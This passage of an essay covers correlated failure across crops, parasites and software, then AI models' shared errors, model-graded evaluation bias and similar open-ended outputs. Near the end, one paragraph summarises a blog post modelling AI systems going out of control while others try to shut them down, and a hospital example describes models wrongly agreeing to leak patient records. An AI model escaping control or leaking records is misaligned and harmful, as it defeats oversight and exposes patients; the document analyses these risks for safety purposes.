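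Between late February and June 1970, race T spread through Florida, Georgia and other southeastern states. Wind carried the spores north into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. One Indiana farmer had planted 15 acres of a new hybrid that did not yet have Texas cytoplasm. Shike reports that the field stood out so much that other farmers drove over to ask what he had done differently.

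Bauer puts the national loss at about 700 million bushels out of a forecast 4.8 billion, or roughly 15%, although drought caused part of it. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss at 16%, worth about $8 billion today. A state-by-state reconstruction in agro.biodiver.se's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) suggests that Illinois may have lost a quarter of its crop, while the northern and western Corn Belt had a normal or good year.

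Almost the whole crop was therefore exposed, but most of it survived because the fungus also needed warm, damp weather. In 1971, seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half a crop, but a cool, dry summer limited the blight and yields set a record. By 1972, companies had returned to pulling tassels, which let them replace the shared cytoplasm, and race T was no longer a threat. Adding more hybrids with the same cytoplasm would not have helped.

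*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the epidemic was mostly bad luck, because a useful technology turned out to have a rare and hidden flaw, whereas textbooks have often blamed breeders for ignoring the dangers of uniformity. Bauer agrees that nobody knew of the flaw when breeders adopted the cytoplasm. But the possibility of unknown flaws is also a reason to use variety as a hedge. If companies had used several kinds of male-sterile cytoplasm, race T would probably have hit only part of the crop, though nobody could have predicted which part. Variety among the inbred lines did not provide this hedge because it did not extend to the cytoplasm.

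A shared weakness can devastate even a genetically varied species. The National Research Council gives the example of the American chestnut, which a single fungus almost wiped out. The council considers such cases unusual, however. Crop varieties that share a critical gene are more often similar in other ways too, so overall similarity is still a useful warning sign.

### Planting varieties together

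Farmers in Yunnan, a province in southwestern China, faced a different fungal disease, rice blast. Glutinous (sticky) rice was worth more than their hybrid rice but was so susceptible to blast that they grew it only in tiny plots. In a trial that Youyong Zhu and colleagues published in 2000, farmers planted four rows of resistant hybrid rice between each row of glutinous rice, and the researchers compared these fields with fields of a single variety. One of the researchers, Mundt, describes the trial in a chapter of Mew, Borromeo and Hardy's *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001). The trial covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in 1999.

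Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixed fields than in fields where the rice grew alone, and Rice Today reports that the rice yielded 89% more. According to a summary by Berkelaar (2004), the hybrid rice yielded as much per hectare as it did alone, and the farmers had stopped using fungicide by the end of the second year.

Mundt thinks that mixtures work mainly because susceptible plants are further apart, so fewer spores reach them. Suppose that spores land at random, a share *m* of the plants is susceptible, and the resistant plants pass nothing on. Each infection then causes *m* times as many new ones as it would in a fully susceptible field, so after *n* rounds of infection the disease is at *m*<sup>*n*</sup> of the level it would reach there. If one plant in five is susceptible, that is 4% after two rounds and less than 1% after three. Real spores often land on the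 same row they came from, so mixing reduces the disease by less than this in each round.

The glutinous rice was also taller than the hybrid, and its heads may have been drier and less suitable for the fungus. The trial can't fully separate the effects of height and dryness from the effect of distance. But planting together two varieties that were equally susceptible to the same strains would have left the spores plenty of plants to infect, and Berkelaar notes that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. Mundt writes that finding a good mixture takes knowledge of the crop and the pathogen, and "significant field testing".

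Part of this benefit depends on contagion. A resistant plant protects its susceptible neighbour by stopping spores that would otherwise reach it. But when two AI models calculate the same dose separately, improving one does not make the other err less often.

A wheat trial shows how little a mixture may add. *Mix and manage* reports three years of yields under heavy attack from wheat blast, without fungicide. Grown alone, a susceptible variety yielded 1,357 kg per hectare, a moderately tolerant one 2,155 kg and a resistant one 2,822 kg. We can compare each mixture with the average of its two varieties, weighted by their shares:

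| Mixture | Weighted average (kg/ha) | Actual yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 67% susceptible, 33% tolerant | 1,620 | 1,662 |
| 67% susceptible, 33% resistant | 1,840 | 1,890 |
| 67% tolerant, 33% resistant | 2,375 | 2,497 |
| 33% tolerant, 67% resistant | 2,602 | 2,630 |

The mixtures did only 1 to 5% better than these averages, and none beat the resistant variety on its own. If a farmer has a variety that resists the disease, mixing in a weaker one for diversity doesn't help against that disease, though it might help against a new strain that overcomes the resistance.

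Mundt notes that mixtures tend to work better on farms than in small experimental plots. In East Germany, the share of barley land planted with mixtures rose from nothing in 1980 to 92% in 1990, while the severity of powdery mildew, a fungal disease, fell from 50% to 10%. This is encouraging, but without a comparison region we can't tell how much of the fall the mixtures caused.

Japanese breeders have shown that a crop can be almost uniform and still have useful diversity. Koshihikari, a popular rice, is extremely susceptible to blast, so breeders developed nearly identical lines that carry different genes for blast resistance. Officials in Niigata prefecture blend four of these lines into the seed that farmers plant. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* describes two years of trials on about 600 fields a year, after which the prefecture switched all 94,000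 hectares of its Koshihikari to the blend in 2005. A genome-wide measure would show very little diversity in these fields. It would probably have shown more in the American corn of 1970, but that corn lacked diversity in the genes that determined its susceptibility to that year's blight.

### How far host diversity limits parasites

Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies, counting disease-causing microbes as parasites. In crop experiments, diversity reduced parasitism by about half, with estimates from 42 to 57% depending on which studies they included and how they averaged them. In experiments on other organisms, mostly invertebrates, the reduction was about 20%. In 22 studies of wild populations, there was no consistent link between diversity and parasitism. The average correlation was −0.03 (95% confidence interval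 −0.21 to 0.15).

Gibson and Nguyen had expected the strongest effect in crops. Resistance in crops often depends on single genes with large effects, and breeders test varieties for it, so researchers can choose varieties they know differ in resistance. In the wild, parasites can also help maintain diversity. If they mostly attack the most common genetic types, rare types gain an advantage, so heavy parasitism can go with high diversity. The wild studies also measured diversity with genetic markers, which may predict disease resistance as poorly as neutral diversity predicts extinction risk.

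Among threatened species, the more diverse populations did have fewer parasites, with a correlation of −0.54. But Gibson and Nguyen added this comparison after registering their study plan, and the difference between threatened and other species weakened when they used a looser definition of "threatened".

An earlier meta-analysis by Ekroth and colleagues (2019) covered 23 studies of organisms other than crops and also found a moderate protective effect. The effect appeared in field studies but not laboratory studies, and against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not macroparasites, such as worms. Gibson and Nguyen found neither difference in their experimental data, although the two analyses shared 14 studies. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) reanalysed 211 non-plant comparisons from both meta-analyses. The difference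 between microparasites and macroparasites reappeared, but the estimates for field and laboratory studies were similar.

Paplauskas found that diversity gave significant protection only against parasites that infect a single host species. These specialists may need to match a host's genes closely, so a mixture of hosts hinders them, whereas a generalist can infect many kinds of host. This fits the view that diversity protects only if hosts differ in their susceptibility to the parasite in question. However, the number of host species a parasite infects is only a rough guide to how closely it must match its host's genes. Populations that were naturally more diverse, rather than bred or assembled by researchers, had no measurable protection.

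For correlated failure, the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average. A uniform population that meets one strain of a specialist parasite should either mostly resist it or mostly succumb, while a mixed one should more often fall in between. Paplauskas also tested this and found that, across all the data, diversity had no effect on how much outcomes varied. In the case that best fits the theory, specialist parasites with little diversity of their own, host diversity seemed to make outcomes less variable, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The evidence that diversity lowers the average amount of disease is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents extreme outbreaks.

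### Descent as a stand-in for traits

Conservationists who want to save species with a wide range of traits rarely have enough data on those traits. Many instead use phylogenetic diversity, which measures how much evolutionary history a set of species covers. They assume that distant relatives will have different traits. Someone who chooses AI models with a large lineage distance between them, hoping they will fail on different inputs, makes a similar assumption.

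Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested the assumption on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. From each group of species, they chose sets that maximised phylogenetic diversity, sets that maximised the diversity of traits directly, and random sets. If *P*, *B* and *R* are the trait diversity of the three kinds of set, their score is

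(*P* − *R*) / (*B* − *R*)

A score of 100% means that choosing by descent works as well as choosing by traits, and zero means that it works no better than chance. The average was 18%. By the formula Mazel and colleagues use, this is 18% of the largest possible gain over random choice, though they call it an 18% gain over random choice. If random sets scored 100 for trait diversity and the best sets scored 150, sets chosen by descent would score 109, not 118.

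Scores for individual groups ranged from −85% to 92%. Choosing by descent beat random choice on average in 88% of the groups. But a conservationist chooses only once, and when Mazel and colleagues compared single sets, the one chosen by descent had less trait diversity than the random one 36% of the time.

Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, object that phylogenetic diversity is meant to preserve features that may prove useful in the future, not only the traits ecologists measure today. This is a fair defence of its use in conservation, and it resembles the argument for using varied AI models to protect against unforeseen failures. But the defence is hard to test because nobody can yet measure those future-useful features.

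Mazel and colleagues suggest two reasons why descent can be a poor guide to how much species' traits differ. First, close relatives sometimes differ greatly, as do the cheetah and a smaller desert cat that share the Sahara, and the hyena and aardwolf that share southern Africa. Selecting for distant relatives tends to include only one of each pair and may leave out the one with the more unusual traits. Second, distant relatives can be alike. Many bats in New Guinea diverged long ago but still have similar traits. Lineage distance could be a poor guide to differences between AI models for the same two reasons.

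## What probability theory says about failing together

Choosing models by provider or lineage means guessing how often they will fail on the same inputs. If two models have answered the same test questions, their results give that rate directly. Probability theory relates this rate to each model's own failure rate and shows how much protection to expect from adding more models.

Give a model a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. The error correlation (ρ) of two models is the ordinary correlation between their two columns of marks. If the models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

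p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two columns is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 5.5% of the time when ρ = 0.5. In the hospital with the outdated dosing table, each model was wrong for 5% of patients and both were wrong for 4%, so ρ was about 0.79.

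Correlation matters more as models improve. When two models have the same failure rate *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the second is wrong on a fraction *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) of the questions the first gets wrong. At ρ = 0.5, this fraction is 55% if each model is wrong 10% of the time and about 50% if each is wrong 1% of the time. Cutting both error rates from 10% to 1% would make joint failures 100 times rarer if the models were independent, but only 11 times rarer if ρ stayed at 0.5.

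A low ρ can also be misleading when one model is much better than the other. Suppose the better model is wrong on 1% of questions and the worse one on 10%, including every question the better one gets wrong. The worse model never catches any of the better one's errors, yet ρ is only 0.30.

### Why separate development is not enough

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before language models. To protect a critical system such as flight control, they could have several teams write programs to the same specification and let a majority vote decide the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by separate teams almost never fail independently, as engineers had hoped they would.

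They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, which is a measure of how hard the input is. Now draw two programs at random. On any given input, one program's failure has no bearing on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

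E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, even programs developed separately will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

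The effect can be large. Suppose programs fail with probability 0.82 on the hardest 10% of inputs and 0.02 on the rest. A single program fails 10% of the time (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02). Two programs both fail with probability

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068

Both programs fail on 6.8% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent, and the correlation ρ is 0.64. When the first program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input is hard, and on a hard input the second program will probably fail too.

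Engineers who assume independence may therefore build far too little redundancy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but the designers need 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

Sometimes adding programs makes a vote worse. On an input that defeats most of the population, a larger panel is more likely to contain a wrong majority. With the failure chances above, and assuming that a wrong majority always wins the vote, the results are as follows:

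| Number of programs | Vote fails if programs are independent | Vote fails if 10% of inputs are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% |

Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven was the best number of programs, and another in which each added program made the system less reliable. They also proved that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single program if no input causes more than half the programs in the population to fail.

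These theorems concern averages over a population, but a hospital buys two particular models, which might fail on entirely different inputs even if most pairs do not. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, therefore conclude that engineers have to measure dependence rather than assume any particular level of it, including zero.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to one AI model that writes software and another that checks it. If *b*(x) is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw in task *x*, and *t*(x) is the chance that the checker misses it, the share of tasks in which a flaw escapes is E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). Ghanem argues that shared training material increases the covariance, because a model that has learned to treat a faulty pattern as normal will tend both to write it and to let it pass. To test a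 pair, he suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A checker that misses 60% of the writer's flaws and 30% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2.

AI models may also violate Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that programmers make mistakes independently on any given input, in a way that makes joint failure more likely. For example, two models distilled from the same teacher can share an error on an input that most other models get right.

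### Making different inputs hard

If difficulty causes joint failure, a developer can try to build programs that find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, for example with different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and the joint failure rate of one program from each is

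E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method again has a failure chance of 0.82 on a hard 10% of inputs and 0.02 elsewhere, but the two hard sets do not overlap. Joint failure is then

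0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0036

or 0.36%. Two programs built by the same method would both fail 6.8% of the time, and two independent ones 1%. Both methods are as unreliable as before, and the whole improvement comes from moving the difficult inputs apart.

Littlewood and Miller's result is the best theoretical case for diversity, but it gives no reason to expect negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system, and in experiments, programs written by separate teams have tended to fail together. A more modest benefit is easier to count on. Even when the covariance is positive, two programs built by different methods should on average fail together less often than two built by the same method, provided that the methods are equally reliable and same-method pairs have the same joint failure rate under each. Littlewood and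 Miller also proved that if a system fails only when all its programs fail, the best design spreads the programs as evenly as possible across the available methods. With five programs and three otherwise equal methods, two programs each from A and B and one from C are better than three from A and one each from B and C.

Real methods are rarely equally good, so choosing a checker means weighing difference against quality. Suppose a drafting model and its checker are each wrong 10% of the time, with a ρ of 0.5 between their errors. They are then wrong together 5.5% of the time. A checker that failed independently could be wrong almost 55% of the time and still produce fewer joint failures. But if it were wrong half the time, exactly one of the two models would be wrong on half of all prescriptions. Each of those disagreements would go to a pharmacist, and the low joint failure rate would be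 of little use if staff came to ignore the alarms.

Using different methods also helps less reliably under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct examples in which a majority vote of three programs built by different methods is wrong more often than a vote of three built by the same method, even though every program has the same failure rate. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mixture of methods when two out of three programs must work.

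### How many models is a set worth?

People often want a single number for how much variety a set of models contains. One candidate is the effective number of models. If *N* models have the same failure rate and every pair has the same ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or district may give similar answers. If the marks of *N* independent models on a question each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*N*. If each pair of marks has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The effective number is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance.

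Five models at ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of models at ρ = 0.5 counts as more than two.

| Number of models | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, since *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates about 0.52 for five real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models that judged text and found that they were worth about two independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly runs into the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings by one model are worth between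 one and two independent ratings.

The limit of 1/ρ applies only if each new model is as correlated with the others as they are with one another. A model whose failures are less correlated with theirs could raise the effective number above 1/ρ. The table is therefore a reason to look for a different sort of model instead of another similar one, but it does not prove that all large sets are wasteful.

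Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for the error rate itself. In their model, each AI system has a hidden score on every yes-or-no question, and it answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is the same for all systems and reflects how easy the question is, while the rest is particular to each system. With enough systems, the particular parts average out but the shared part remains, so the group still fails on questions that are hard enough to defeat most of its members. If each system is right with probability α > ½ and the correlation between hidden scores is ρ, even the best way of combining endlessly many answers is wrong at the rate

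Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For systems that are right 90% of the time, with a hidden correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%. This correlation is between scores that nobody can observe, and it is higher than the correlation between the right-or-wrong records it produces, so a measured ρ cannot simply go into the formula.

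Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if the models' errors are independent, a buyer who can afford *k* models should choose the *k* most accurate. Choosing a less accurate model for variety can be justified only if errors are dependent.

### The questions that every model gets wrong

The effective number describes the variance of an average, but it does not determine the all-wrong rate (β), which is the share of questions that every model in a set gets wrong. This rate limits how accurate many ways of combining models can be.

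A router sends each question to one model. A cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. A majority vote returns the most common answer. All three return an answer that some member of the set gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the consequence, and the proof is short:

1. On a share β of the questions, every member's answer is wrong.
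2. Any method that returns one member's answer must therefore return a wrong answer on all of those questions.
3. It can be right only on the remaining questions, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β.

A perfect router, which always picked a model with the right answer if there was one, would reach this ceiling. Its gain over the best single model would be the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus β. If the best model is wrong on 10% of questions and β is 4%, no router, cascade or vote can add more than six percentage points. A real one may add much less, because it can choose a wrong answer when another model has the right one.

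The ceiling does not apply to a system that can give an answer none of its members gave. A model that reads the others' drafts and then writes its own answer might correct them all, and so might a pharmacist who steps in when the models disagree.

Chen uses a classical fact about probability to show that, with three or more models, β cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models, which researchers report more often. For example, suppose three models, A, B and C, answer yes-or-no questions, and A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. C's errors could follow either of two rules. Under rule 1, C is wrong exactly when only one of A and B is wrong. Under rule 2, C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. The four rows below are equally likely.

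| A | B | C under rule 1 | C under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Under either rule, C is wrong half the time and any two of the three models are independent, so every pairwise ρ is zero. Yet β is 0 under rule 1, ¼ under rule 2, and ⅛ if all three models are fully independent. The pairwise correlations are identical in all three cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

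The set with the lowest β also isn't always the best one for voting. Under rule 1, the three models are never all wrong, but two of them are wrong in three rows out of four. A majority vote is therefore wrong 75% of the time, compared with 25% under rule 2.

Models that are wrong half the time are an extreme example, but the problem remains at lower error rates. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and every pair is independent, β can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. Full independence would make it 0.1%, so someone who checked only the pairs and inferred full independence could underestimate β tenfold.

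In larger sets, the all-wrong rate β depends heavily on why the models fail together. Suppose that each model is wrong 10% of the time and every pair has a ρ of 0.5. One possible cause is a common shock, a set of inputs on which all models fail at once, as almost all American corn was susceptible to race T in 1970. A shock covering 5.3% of inputs would produce these figures if each model also failed independently on 5% of the remaining inputs. The all-wrong rate would then stay at about 5.3% however many models there were. Another possibility is that difficulty varies smoothly from input to input. If it follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same failure rate and ρ, the all-wrong rate is 2.4% for five models and 0.7% for twenty.

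Chen proves that when a set of models is subject to a common shock, estimating β from pairwise correlations, using a standard statistical model in which difficulty varies smoothly, gives too low a figure. The factor by which it is too low grows without limit as more models are added. He also reports an underestimate among real models, though a much smaller one. He recommends directly counting the questions on a test set that every model gets wrong, which takes many questions when such failures are rare. If a hospital tries 300 representative prescriptions and finds none on which every model is wrong, β could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence).

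### When a single failure is enough for harm

So far, more independence has mostly been good, because the harm came when all the models failed, or most of them. In other systems, one failure is enough. Suppose five departments of a hospital each use a model that can send patient records outside, and each model wrongly agrees to 2% of improper requests. An outsider sends the same improper request to all five. If the models are independent, the chance that all of them agree is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, while the chance that at least one agrees is

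1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If the departments used five copies of one model that always behaved identically, both chances would be 2%. In the table's intermediate case, all five models fail together on 1% of requests and otherwise each fails independently about 1% of the time.

| What counts as system failure | Five identical models | Half of each model's failures shared | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
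| All five fail | 2% | 1% | 0.0000003% |
| At least three fail | 2% | 1% | 0.008% |
| At least one fails | 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Diversity therefore makes a leak less likely if all five models must fail for one to happen, and more likely if any one model can leak the records alone. In the second case, the hospital would do better to use its most reliable model in every department, or to let fewer models send records.

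Many harms lie between these extremes. In every column of the table, an average of 0.1 of the five models fail per request, so if the damage is proportional to the number of failures, diversity doesn't change the expected damage. It only replaces a few large incidents with many small ones. This helps if large incidents are disproportionately bad, for instance because the pharmacists can correct one department's prescriptions in a day but not the whole hospital's.

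*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem among well-meaning people. If each of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of whether the step is good, the step will be taken too often. Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one overestimates the benefits. Judgements that vary independently make this worse, because the agent that overestimates the benefits most decides the outcome.

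Extra models can help if they can stop one another. A blog post, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, considers a group of AI systems in which any member might go out of control and the others try to shut it down. If the others can stop only a system less capable than the best of them, the group's safety depends on its most capable member. Adding systems then doesn't help, and it does harm if more capable systems are more likely to go out of control. If the others can combine their capabilities, a larger group is usually safer. But when the post simulated systems whose capabilities had drifted far apart, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 systems. The simulations drew each system's capability independently, and the post leaves open what would happen if several systems went out of control together.

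The hospital could also release records only when all five models approve, so that a leak would require all five to fail. If the models fail independently, this would cut the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 3 in a billion. But if each model also wrongly refuses 2% of proper requests, the hospital would turn down 9.6% of them.

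## Surveys of shared wrong answers across many models

Public leaderboards record hundreds of AI models' answers to the same test questions, so researchers can check how often models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two of these leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

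For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, pairs matched 60% of the time on average. They would have matched a third of the time if they had picked at random among each question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random picks would.

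Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would probably also match more than a third of the time. Comparing pairs of models with one another is more informative. Kim and colleagues did this with a regression, which estimates the separate effect of each feature two models share. The first row below gives the matching rate for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and the other rows give the percentage points to add to that rate.

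| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Buying from a second company helps a little. On HELM, it lowers how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong from about 62% to 60%. On Hugging Face, changing both company and architecture lowers this rate from 54% to 40%, which is still three times the rate for random picks. Accuracy matters much more than company on HELM, where two strong models from different companies give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

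Two strong models can still share fewer wrong answers in total than two weak ones. Suppose two strong models are both wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, while two weak models are both wrong on 20% and give the same wrong answer on 52% of those. The strong pair shares a wrong answer on 3.7% of questions and the weak pair on 10.4%. The strong pair is still safer, but comparing the two models' answers would miss a larger share of its errors.

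Some pairs of models from different companies made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A hospital that bought both models so that each could catch the other's errors would have had almost no more protection than with one.

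Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

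In a further simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among markets where firms used AI models, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when every firm used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of algorithmic monoculture predicts. But firms did best when they used the newest model from each AI company. Although these models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, they were also more accurate, which in this case mattered more than variety.

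### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for this. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and define it as

κ<sub>p</sub> = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

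To find the observed agreement, they use the probability that each model gives to each option. They multiply the two models' probabilities for an option, add up the products over all the options, and average the result over all the questions. This gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and every question has *n* options, it is

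*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)/(*n* − 1)

A κ<sub>p</sub> of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always certain of their choice. Each is right on 80 questions. Both are right on 70, exactly one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65.3%. The observed agreement depends on how many of the 10 questions both models missed have matching wrong answers.

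| | Same wrong answer on 8 of the 10 | Different wrong answers on all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 78% | 70% |
| Similarity (κ<sub>p</sub>) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The error correlation is the same in both columns because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. κ<sub>p</sub> is higher when the wrong answers match, which is the more dangerous case if one model checks the other.

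Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that closely related models from one company wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training may contribute to it. Using a different network design, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

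Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but they used the same leaderboard, so the two surveys are not fully independent. HELM provides separate support. The models in both surveys are also old. The newest ones in the résumé test, for instance, came out in 2024, and the trend may not have continued at the same pace.

### What similarity does to models that judge models

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, it will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

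Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 70. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts the 65 correct answers they share and 9 wrong ones. It also rejects the five answers on which only the weaker model was right, so it gives the weaker model a score of 74 instead of 70. If their wrong answers matched on a third of the 15, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the score would be correct.

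Kim and colleagues used one model's answers on HELM as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

In Goel and colleagues' test, nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger model, Meta's Llama. But when the same questions were multiple-choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

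The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across judges. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models deserve higher grades and are also more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make it impartial.

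Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had specialised in a task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker model's 79.2%. The gains were larger where the two models' mistakes were initially less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in the models' accuracy, so difference seems to help, but by less than the unadjusted figure suggests.

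### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model they studied. They then scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

Each model's responses to the same request were very repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

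For comparison, responses to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two people describing the same phone case will also write more similar texts than two people writing about different things. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with different requests shows only the scale of the measure.

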